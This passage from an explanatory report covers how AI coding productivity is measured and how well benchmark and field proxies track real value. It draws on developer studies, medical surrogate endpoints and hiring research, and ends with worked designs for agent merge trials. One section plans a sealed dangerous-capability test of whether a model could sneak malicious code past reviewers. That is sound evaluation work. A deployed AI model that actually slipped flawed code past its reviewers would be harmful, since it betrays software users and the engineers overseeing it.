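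For example, suppose ten tasks take an hour each by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, cutting the total by 30%, from ten hours to seven. If developers hold back the four tasks where AI helps most, an experiment on the rest will find a saving of only 10%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of that experiment's data, estimated a 20% speed-up under assumptions that its author chose in order to produce a high figure.

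The time spent on a task had also become harder to measure. Some developers did another task while they waited for an agent to finish the first, so they couldn't say how long either had taken.

The refusals show that these developers strongly prefer to work with AI, but they do not prove that it now makes them much faster. In the first experiment, AI slowed the group down, yet some participants said it made their work less effortful, and many kept using Cursor afterwards. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026, but describes its data as only very weak evidence for how much.

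### Asking people about value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked about value in three ways, for example how many months it would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2.

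People who choose new tasks because AI makes them quick, such as the researcher with the dashboard, would give answers like these. The gap between speed and value is more believable than either number, because the same people answered both kinds of question and a general tendency to exaggerate would have raised both answers. The exact size of the gap is doubtful, though, because two value questions that METR intended to be roughly equivalent produced noticeably different answers.

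There are other reasons to think the answers are too high. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 experiment, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents put the increase at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

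However, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit of an employee's extra output.

### What 100,000 developers shipped

Records of people's work don't depend on their memory or opinions. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records of their activity with Microsoft's data on which tools each used. They distinguish three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work under a developer's supervision; and agents that work alone and return a finished pull request.

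Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted AI with a developer who had been about equally active exactly one year earlier, and who had opened a pull request on the corresponding date. They then compared how the two developers' activity changed over the following 30 weeks. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading because developers often take up a new tool at the start of a busy period, and many apparent non-users may be using AI privately.

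As a check, they also applied the method to two tools without AI, which should bring few gains. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect. Docker, a tool for packaging software so that it runs on any machine, was followed by a lasting 23% increase in commits, the bundles of changes that developers save. The increase for supervised agents was much larger, at 109%, so busy periods alone are unlikely to explain it.

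The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A release is a packaged version of the software with its own version number.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
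| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The gains shrink at almost every step towards finished software. Demirer and colleagues don't report a separate release figure for autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves.

These percentages are averages across people, so they don't measure growth in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. This matters because the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter and by 62% in the most active.

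The release figure is also less certain than the others. The estimate for supervised use was 29% among people who adopted Claude Code but close to zero among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's own supervised agent. The estimate covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool. A count of releases also doesn't measure what each one contains, so it would stay the same if a project with monthly releases put twice as many improvements into each one.

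The step from release to use is the hardest to observe. Demirer and colleagues looked for evidence of it in app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and the number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled from its 2023 level. If people had wanted the extra software, each month's new releases should together have collected more ratings or downloads in their first three months. Those totals stayed roughly flat for iPhone and Android apps and continued an earlier decline for Chrome extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

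Either the additional apps were worse, or people had no time to discover them. The data can't show which, and they cover barely a year of agent use. They also leave out software that companies build for themselves or sell to other companies. A program that never appears in an app store but saves 20 accountants an hour a day may be worth more than a thousand unused apps. The study of individual developers is similarly limited to public code. It is also observational, so people who adopted AI may have differed from their matches in ways the researchers couldn't see.

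### Weak links

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with the economic idea of weak links. If every stage of production needs the others, the stages that AI doesn't improve hold back the whole. A simplified version of their model has only two inputs:

```
Y = (½ A⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)
```

Y is final output, A is the output of the stages where AI helps, such as writing code, and H is the output of the stages that people still do, such as review and design. All three equal 1 before AI arrives. The exponents give the formula an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, the value Demirer and colleagues estimated. This elasticity measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, more of one can't make up for any shortage of the other, just as extra left shoes are no use without right ones.

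Suppose A rises to 2.8, matching the 180% increase in commits, and H stays at 1. A⁻³ is then about 0.046, and the average of 0.046 and 1 is 0.523. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives a Y of 1.24, so output rises by 24%. Doubling A would have raised it by 21%. As A grows without limit, A⁻³ falls to zero and Y approaches 1.26, so the gain never exceeds 26%.

After that, improving the human stages raises output much more than improving coding further. If A is 2.8 and H rises by a quarter, output goes from 1.24 to 1.53, which is a larger gain than the whole increase in coding produced.

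The equal weights are only illustrative. In the full model, five steps lead from lines of code to a release, and at each step the work from the previous stage has a weight of about 75%. With those values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%:

```
(1 − 0.75⁵)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.09
```

The 10% estimate for autocomplete matches the model but doesn't confirm it, because the researchers chose the model's values to fit the autocomplete results. The 20% figure for supervised agents is more informative. It is well above the 9% ceiling, as we would expect if agents help with later stages as well as with writing code. The ceiling rises as AI takes over stages that humans did. In the two-input formula, if AI raised both A and H to 2.8, output would also rise to 2.8.

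The ceiling also assumes that people spend no more time on the human stages than before. Suppose programmers used to spend half their time writing code, and AI now writes all of it. If they move those hours to review and design, H doubles, and the maximum gain in the formula rises from 26% to 152%. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that developers would shift their time this way and call leaving out this shift a significant simplification.

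Thomas Kwa of METR uses such shifts to argue that the bottlenecks are weaker, at least in AI research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers originally spent half of their time coding and now divide their time to produce the most research. An elasticity of 0.3 would then mean that AI had made coding about 114 times as fast and that researchers now spent 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible, concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5, and estimates that AI has more than doubled what each researcher achieves.

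The argument depends on what the additional code is worth. Kwa gives several reasons the estimate could be too high, including that AI may use more lines for the same function and that researchers may be producing code that is barely useful or just fun to make. If AI code were 1.83 times as long as human code, the eightfold increase would shrink to 4.4-fold, and the estimated gain would be about twofold. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. The two elasticities could both be about right, because one concerns the steps from code to release on GitHub and the other concerns research inside a single company.

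### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

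It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to coworkers whose use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing as they used it more, to roughly 1.5 times the original level. The rest of the doubling happened across all developers at once, so AI may or may not have caused it.

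He et al. found little sign that the engineers had simply split their work into smaller pieces, as Goodhart's law suggests they might. Output hardly changed when the company announced the target, which is hard to explain if the engineers were gaming it. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, though this is weaker evidence than it seems because AI tends to write more lines for the same task. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

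Most of the strain fell on reviewers. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took on more of the reviewing, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

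Code quality didn't obviously suffer. Developers didn't revert a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues point out that these signals miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain, and they call the number of pull requests only a proxy for productivity. Pull request counts also leave out costs. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and the cost of AI per pull request rose more than tenfold.

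The company is close to a best case, with generous budgets and many new projects. In code repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12%, which could have been due to chance. This difference may help explain why METR's developers, who worked on large, old projects, had such different results in 2025.

### Validating the field measures

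Other records of real work give very different figures. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) found that Microsoft engineers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's equivalent merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. These engineers already had other AI tools, so the figure measures what the new agents added to those.

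*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science* of more than 30 million commits, estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. If people had written as many functions as before and AI had added the rest, the number of functions would have risen by 41%. AI therefore probably wrote much of the code that people would otherwise have written themselves. When an AI company or one of its customers truthfully announces that AI writes most of its code, readers can infer almost nothing about how much more it produces.

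Results on quality conflict too. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros. In those data, individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. Faros sells tools for tracking engineers' work, so it has an interest in finding problems for managers to track. Still, its data include incidents, which the study of the company with the doubling target couldn't measure.

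Some of these studies cover different tools and years, so their results needn't agree. They also count different things, and each count can change without a change in the value of the software. Field measures come from real work, so they require less extrapolation to the real-world goal than benchmarks do, but that extrapolation still needs evidence. A company could check, for example, whether the teams whose pull requests doubled also resolved more of their customers' problems than other teams did. If not, the number of pull requests would be a poor guide to what the company had gained from AI.

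## Checking a proxy against the goal and designing from the purpose

Anyone who relies on a proxy, whether it is a benchmark score or a count of merged pull requests, needs evidence that it tracks the goal closely enough for their decision. That evidence comes from comparing the proxy with a criterion, and there are three different things to test:

1. Order: systems with higher scores also do better on the criterion.
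2. Level: the score predicts how well a system does on the criterion.
3. Improvement: changes that raise a system's score also raise its performance on the criterion.

In this invented example, a benchmark passes the order test and fails the level test.

| Model | Benchmark score | Changes that maintainers accept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% |
| B | 70% | 22% |
| C | 80% | 55% |
| D | 90% | 58% |

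A company can use the benchmark to pick the best of these models, but can't tell from the scores which models produce acceptable changes at least half the time. Between A and B, a ten-point increase in benchmark score comes with a two-point increase in acceptance. At that rate, C's acceptance would be 24%, but it is 55%.

The table isn't enough to settle the improvement test. C may be a larger model than B with more training of every kind, which would raise both numbers. If B's developer trained it only on tasks resembling the benchmark, B might also score 80% while maintainers still accepted 22% of its changes. To run the test, someone has to change a system and measure both numbers before and after.

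### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem when the outcome they care about takes years to observe. They often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, an earlier event that they expect to predict the outcome. Blood pressure works as a surrogate. Ellenberg (1993) explains in *Surrogate endpoints* that lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but that researchers had amply demonstrated that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes. Trials of a new blood pressure drug therefore only have to show that the drug lowers blood pressure.

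In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a perfect surrogate would have to do. As *Informed decision‐making* summarises it, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The surrogate therefore has to predict the outcome and, more demandingly, capture the treatment's whole effect on it. Once doctors know a patient's surrogate result, learning which treatment the patient received shouldn't change their prediction. For a programming benchmark, the condition would be:

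```
P(accepted | test result, model) = P(accepted | test result)
```

Suppose two models each pass the tests on 80 of 100 tasks, but maintainers would accept 60 of the first model's passing changes and only 40 of the second's. The tests fail Prentice's condition because knowing which model wrote a passing change still helps predict whether maintainers would accept it. Real tests probably fail it too, since the maintainers in METR's study found that code quality differed between models.

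*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard, but researchers sometimes report meeting parts of it. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* analysed a trial of treatments for a cancer of the upper throat. Relapse or death within two or three years predicted who would be alive after five, and after accounting for it, the researchers found no significant further effect of treatment. This doesn't prove there was none, because a trial can miss a real effect.

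A surrogate that meets the condition within every trial may still not predict the result of the next one. Schultzberg (2026) proves in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that either property can hold without the other. For instance, a customer support agent's shorter answers might please people with simple questions in one experiment and annoy people with difficult ones in another. Answer length could fully explain the change in satisfaction both times, but evaluators couldn't use it to predict whether the next change to the agent would help. They therefore have to compare many trials to see whether the changes that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most.

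The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic case of a surrogate that failed. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats, assuming this would save lives. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes how CAST tested that assumption by assigning heart attack patients to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo. The researchers had first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats. Of the 755 patients who received encainide or flecainide, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a matching placebo.

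The extra beats passed the order test, because patients who had more of them were more likely to die. But they failed the improvement test, because the drugs also affected the heart in other ways and could trigger fatal rhythms. Training a model towards a benchmark could likewise raise its score while making its work worse in ways the benchmark doesn't check.

The comparison with medicine fails because AI changes so fast. A drug is the same molecule ten years after its trial, and researchers accepted blood pressure as a proxy after many trials of many drugs. A new AI model may come from a different training process, so evidence about its predecessor may not apply. Evaluators do have one advantage over doctors because they can run every model on exactly the same tasks.

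### Work samples in hiring

Psychologists who study hiring check a test by comparing people's scores with how well they do the job, usually as their supervisors rate it. The result is a validity coefficient, a correlation for which 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised decades of such studies. Work samples, in which candidates do part of the job, had the highest coefficient, 0.54.

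In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put the correlation between work samples and job performance at 0.33, following a reanalysis they had published the year before. The old estimate was 0.54, so the estimated share of variation in job performance that work samples account for fell from 29% (0.54²) to 11% (0.33²).

Estimates fell for many kinds of test, largely because earlier researchers had overused a correction. If a firm hires only people with high scores, its employees' scores will be similar, and the correlation between scores and performance will look weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers call this range restriction and adjust their estimates upwards. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom firms had almost never hired based on the test being studied, so there was usually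 little restriction to correct. Earlier researchers had still applied large corrections to these studies, based on studies of applicants.

Newer data also contributed to the change in the estimate for work samples. The 1998 figure drew on a 1974 review, while the new one comes from a 2005 collection of 54 studies, 53 of them on existing employees. The average correlation in those studies was 0.26, and correcting for inconsistency in supervisors' ratings raises it to 0.33. Sackett and colleagues did not correct for range restriction here, so the estimate may be slightly too low.

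Work samples still predict job performance fairly well. Structured interviews now have the highest average validity, 0.42, but it varies more between workplaces. The estimates imply that in about nine workplaces out of ten, validity is at least 0.21 for work samples and 0.18 for structured interviews, so a cautious employer could reasonably prefer the work sample. Sackett and colleagues also found that tests specific to a job generally predicted performance better than tests of general traits, which supports building benchmarks from real work.

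Range restriction affects AI benchmarks too. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with field performance across all models, but the leading models' scores vary only a quarter as much. If the relationship is linear and equally noisy throughout, the correlation among the leaders will be about 0.32. The benchmark would help a buyer choose between leading models much less than the published correlation suggests. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports an extreme case among ten partly trained models. Their scores on one benchmark were bunched near the top, and it could not rank models that later differed by more than 40 points on agent tasks.

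Hiring researchers can pool results from thousands of people whose abilities are largely independent. An AI evaluator may have ten models, several from the same company and nearly all trained on much the same public text and code. If they share a weakness that the benchmark misses, ten models may provide little more evidence than two or three. Waiting for more models doesn't help, because the first ten will be obsolete by the time the next ten arrive.

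### Benchmark scores and results in the field

Few studies have compared AI benchmark scores with results in the field. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined nine benchmarks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google used to present recent models. They could analyse the scoring of eight, and seven of those report the share of tasks passed. Berndt and colleagues say that broad claims about engineering ability would need more support, such as evidence that the scores predict related outcomes. They didn't systematically check how each benchmark's creators had validated it, so some of this evidence may already exist.

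The evidence on the order test is thin. *Copilot Arena* (2025) ranks models by which of their code suggestions developers choose while working. Its ranking of ten models correlated at 0.62 with the coding section of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, but at no more than 0.1 with most standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The 95% interval is roughly −0.6 to 0.7 for a correlation of 0.1, and about 0 to 0.9 for 0.62. The benchmarks could therefore be anywhere from useless to fairly good at predicting developers' choices.

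Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tested directly whether improvement on a benchmark carries over to real work. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, against 80.0% for Fable 5. Hua followed 297 developers who switched, before, during and after the suspension, and compared the changes in their results with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

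The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied five ordinary upgrades, in which 1,208 developers chose to switch to a newer model with a higher benchmark score. The share of their pull requests that were merged fell by 0.9 points (confidence interval −1.9 to +0.2).

However, merging is a weak criterion here. The Fable 5 users had merged about 93% of their pull requests before the model's release, so the rate could rise by only seven more points. The top of the first interval would be more than half of that. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the authors had merged 95% themselves, so a merge mostly means that the author was satisfied. The number of pull requests merged per week has no such ceiling. It rose by 2.4% after upgrades, with an interval from −4.9% to 10.2%, so a large jump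 in output is unlikely but a moderate one is possible.

Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks the older model could already do. If so, a benchmark of harder problems could still pass the improvement test for people who attempt harder work.

The same data also show how comparing different people can mislead. Over seven days in July and August, pull requests that named Opus 4.8 had a merge rate 2.6 points higher than those that named Fable 5. Among pull requests from the same developer and project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points, which could be due to chance.

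Companies with live products can run randomised tests, and a few have compared the results with their offline scores. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) did this for a chat assistant at Meta in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*. They trained a classifier to predict from a conversation whether the user would soon come back, and used it to score new versions of the assistant before live tests of engagement. In eight later tests with 113 comparisons, the raw score gave 72 firm predictions, of which 24 were right and 31 had the wrong direction. A version of the score calibrated on earlier tests gave 75 firm predictions, of which 58 were right and none had the wrong direction.

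Most of that gain came from knowing whether the new model belonged to a more or less capable tier than the old one. When the tiers differed, 31 of the raw score's 32 firm predictions were in the wrong direction, and nobody could have known this without live results. Within the same tier, calibration helped little, if at all. Engagement is also a poor substitute for professional value, since someone may return to an assistant because its first answer was useless.

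The results at the digital bank Nubank are closer to professional work. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, compared 11 versions of an agent that handles late bank cards. The two versions that most reduced failures in offline tests, by about 20 to 25 points, also raised customer satisfaction the most, by up to 37 points. A version that barely improved offline raised satisfaction by almost nothing. But for another agent, which helps customers with overdue debts, satisfaction rose by 40 points when offline failures fell by only 3.5. The offline tests seem to predict the direction of an improvement well, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the product. The bank used offline scores to drop unpromising versions, so we don't know whether customers would have liked any of those.

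*How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain) reports that the code editor company's private benchmark tracks users' experience more closely than public benchmarks do. This is plausible, because the tasks come from real sessions in the editor, but Cursor sells the editor and gives no correlation figure.

Offline scores can also predict almost nothing about real outcomes. Schultzberg had a language model rate how clearly 183 news headlines told readers what they would get, then compared the ratings with past experiments that measured clicks on the headlines. The ratings explained about 2% of the variation in the headlines' effects on clicks. Schultzberg deliberately chose a rating of something the experiments didn't measure, so the result demonstrates a mismatch and isn't typical.

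A good proxy can look weakly related to the goal because noise in either measurement hides part of the relationship. In Schultzberg's main worked example, offline scores actually explain 60% of the variation in live effects but appear to explain only 24%. A biased grader can be more misleading than noise. If a judge model is 3 percentage points less likely to mark a good answer as good when it comes from the new version, a real improvement of 2 points can look like a decline of 0.25.

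Personalisation may cause further gaps. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini asked the models benchmark questions from their own accounts. The answers could differ markedly from those the same models gave without any memory of a user, which is how benchmarks normally test them.

The best support for offline tests comes from companies that built them around one product and checked them against that product's users. Public benchmarks have hardly any such support.

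### May an agent merge updates without review?

An evaluation designed for a single decision can be much more convincing than a general benchmark. For example, a company might want to know whether it can let an agent merge routine package updates without review. Most programs rely on dozens or hundreds of packages that other people write and update. Installing an update usually takes a small pull request that changes a version number, and most updates are harmless.

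The company first limits what the agent may decide. The agent may merge minor updates to packages the company already uses in its internal tools. It must leave major new versions, updates to the login or payment systems, and anything it is unsure about to a person.

Merging a harmful update costs much more than sending a good one to a person for review. The company defines harm in advance as an outage, lost data or a security hole that someone traces to the update within 30 days. If a review takes $15 of an engineer's time and a harmful merge costs $3,000 on average, skipping reviews saves money as long as it adds fewer than one harmful merge in 200, or 0.5%. Reviewers also miss some harmful updates, so requiring the agent's total rate to stay below 0.5% is slightly cautious.

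The test should include every eligible update that arrives after a set date, so that nobody can pick the easy or interesting ones. Old updates would be quicker to collect, but the agent may have learned in training which ones caused trouble. If the same update arrives in 40 of the company's programs, it should count as one case, since they would probably all succeed or fail together.

The company needs more than one grader. Automated tests catch updates that break something immediately. An engineer who doesn't know the agent's verdict then reviews each update as usual. After 30 days, the company searches its incident records for harm that the tests and the engineer both missed.

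The company can do all this in a shadow trial, in which the agent records what it would do but merges nothing. If engineers merge an update that the agent would also have merged, the company can observe its effects. If they reject an update that the agent would have merged, there are no effects to observe, so the company should try it on a copy of its system or count it as harmful.

To find the number of cases, let p be the true rate of harmful merges. The chance of seeing none in n independent merges is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

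```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n
```

A bound of 0.5% therefore requires 600 merges without harm. Only merges that the agent would have made count towards the 600. If 100 updates arrive each week and the agent would merge 75 of them, the trial lasts eight weeks, plus 30 days to wait for late problems. The company should also set a minimum share of updates that the agent must handle itself, because an agent that passed every update to a person would avoid harm without saving any time.

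The company also has to choose the stopping rule before the trial starts. The simplest rule is to stop at the first harmful merge and approve the agent after 600 harmless ones. This rule would reject many good agents, since one that does harm once in 1,000 merges would pass only 55% of the time. If the company extends the trial to 950 merges and allows one harmful merge, the upper bound is still 0.5%, and the same agent would pass about 75% of the time.

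Retries weaken the guarantee. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing the 600-merge trial. If the company makes a useless adjustment after each failure and starts again, the agent has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten trials. The company should therefore limit the number of retries and restart the merge count at zero for each one.

Even 600 harmless merges are weak evidence that the agent would catch a deliberate attack. A criminal might take over a popular package and publish a single malicious update, which an ordinary sample would probably not include. The company would have to plant malicious updates in a copy of its system to see whether the agent catches them.

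After approval, engineers stop reviewing the agent's merges, so the company loses the information it needs to detect a decline. Schultzberg recommends continuing to test a random share of the decisions a system makes on offline evidence alone. Here, engineers could keep reviewing a random one in 20 merges.

### The same skills and a safety threshold

Suppose instead that an AI developer wants to know whether a model could get malicious code into a widely used package without reviewers noticing. If it could, the developer would withhold the model or add safeguards. The model would submit the same kind of pull request, but the evaluation's design has to change almost completely.

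The serious error is now missing an ability the model has, so evaluators should use strong elicitation and many attempts. They should work in a sealed copy of the package and its review system, because trying the attack on software the public uses would be unsafe. Expert reviewers decide whether each attack got through and record those that nearly did. The test ends after one confirmed success, which is enough to show that the model has the ability.

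Evaluators can conclude much less from failed attempts. If 600 attempts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate of one attempt is again 0.5%. At that rate, an attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate would have to be about 0.005%, and evaluators would need roughly 58,000 failed attempts to show that it was that low.

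Evaluators would usually learn more by separately testing the steps the attack requires, such as hiding a flaw from an expert reader. The developer should also set its warning threshold below the level of real danger, because users may find better tools and prompts after release.

### When models change faster than trials finish

Critics of realistic evaluation can reasonably object that it is too slow. The merge trial takes about three months, and Hua lists eight upgrades in Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet families between February and September 2026. A company that ran the full trial for every upgrade would often approve a model that its supplier had already replaced. Cost is a weaker objection here, because engineers review the updates anyway and the trial adds little more than record-keeping.

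Testing in stages removes much of the delay. The company first runs each new model on a few hundred old updates and planted faults, which takes hours, and drops it if it does badly. A model that does well goes into a short shadow trial and then merges a small share of live updates, with random audits. Nubank similarly releases new versions of its agents to 1% to 5% of traffic while it watches the results.

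Engineers can also compare the new model with its predecessor. If the two agree on 970 of 1,000 old updates, an engineer can read the 30 disagreements in a day. The predecessor's record in the field shows the mistakes that both would make, except on kinds of update that neither has handled.

Offline tests can't completely replace live ones. Schultzberg derives a rule for deciding when offline results are enough. A company releases a change if the offline improvement is so large that the risk of no real benefit is at most 10%. It drops a change if the offline result is so bad that the chance of a benefit is at most 10%, and it tests everything else live. In the example where offline scores explain 60% of the variation in live effects, which is a fairly strong relationship, the rule still sends 80% of changes to a live test.

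The rule also works only if the new change resembles those used for calibration. Schultzberg constructs an example with two groups of changes, where offline scores predict nothing within either group but appear to explain 81% of the variation when the groups are combined. A company that calibrated its tests on changes to an agent's instructions therefore shouldn't assume the tests work for a new model, and Meta's reversed predictions are a good reason to check.

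Medical researchers have reached a similar compromise. *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* recommends considering a surrogate endpoint only if it would make a trial much shorter, smaller or cheaper. It also recommends continuing to record deaths from the cancer.

The objection still holds for organisations with little work to observe. A firm with 20 eligible merges a month would need two and a half years to reach 600. It could share results with similar firms or keep reviewing. It could also make mistakes cheaper. If an automatic way to undo bad updates cut the average cost of a harmful merge from $3,000 to $300, the break-even rate would rise to 5%, and 60 harmless merges, or three months of work, would be enough.
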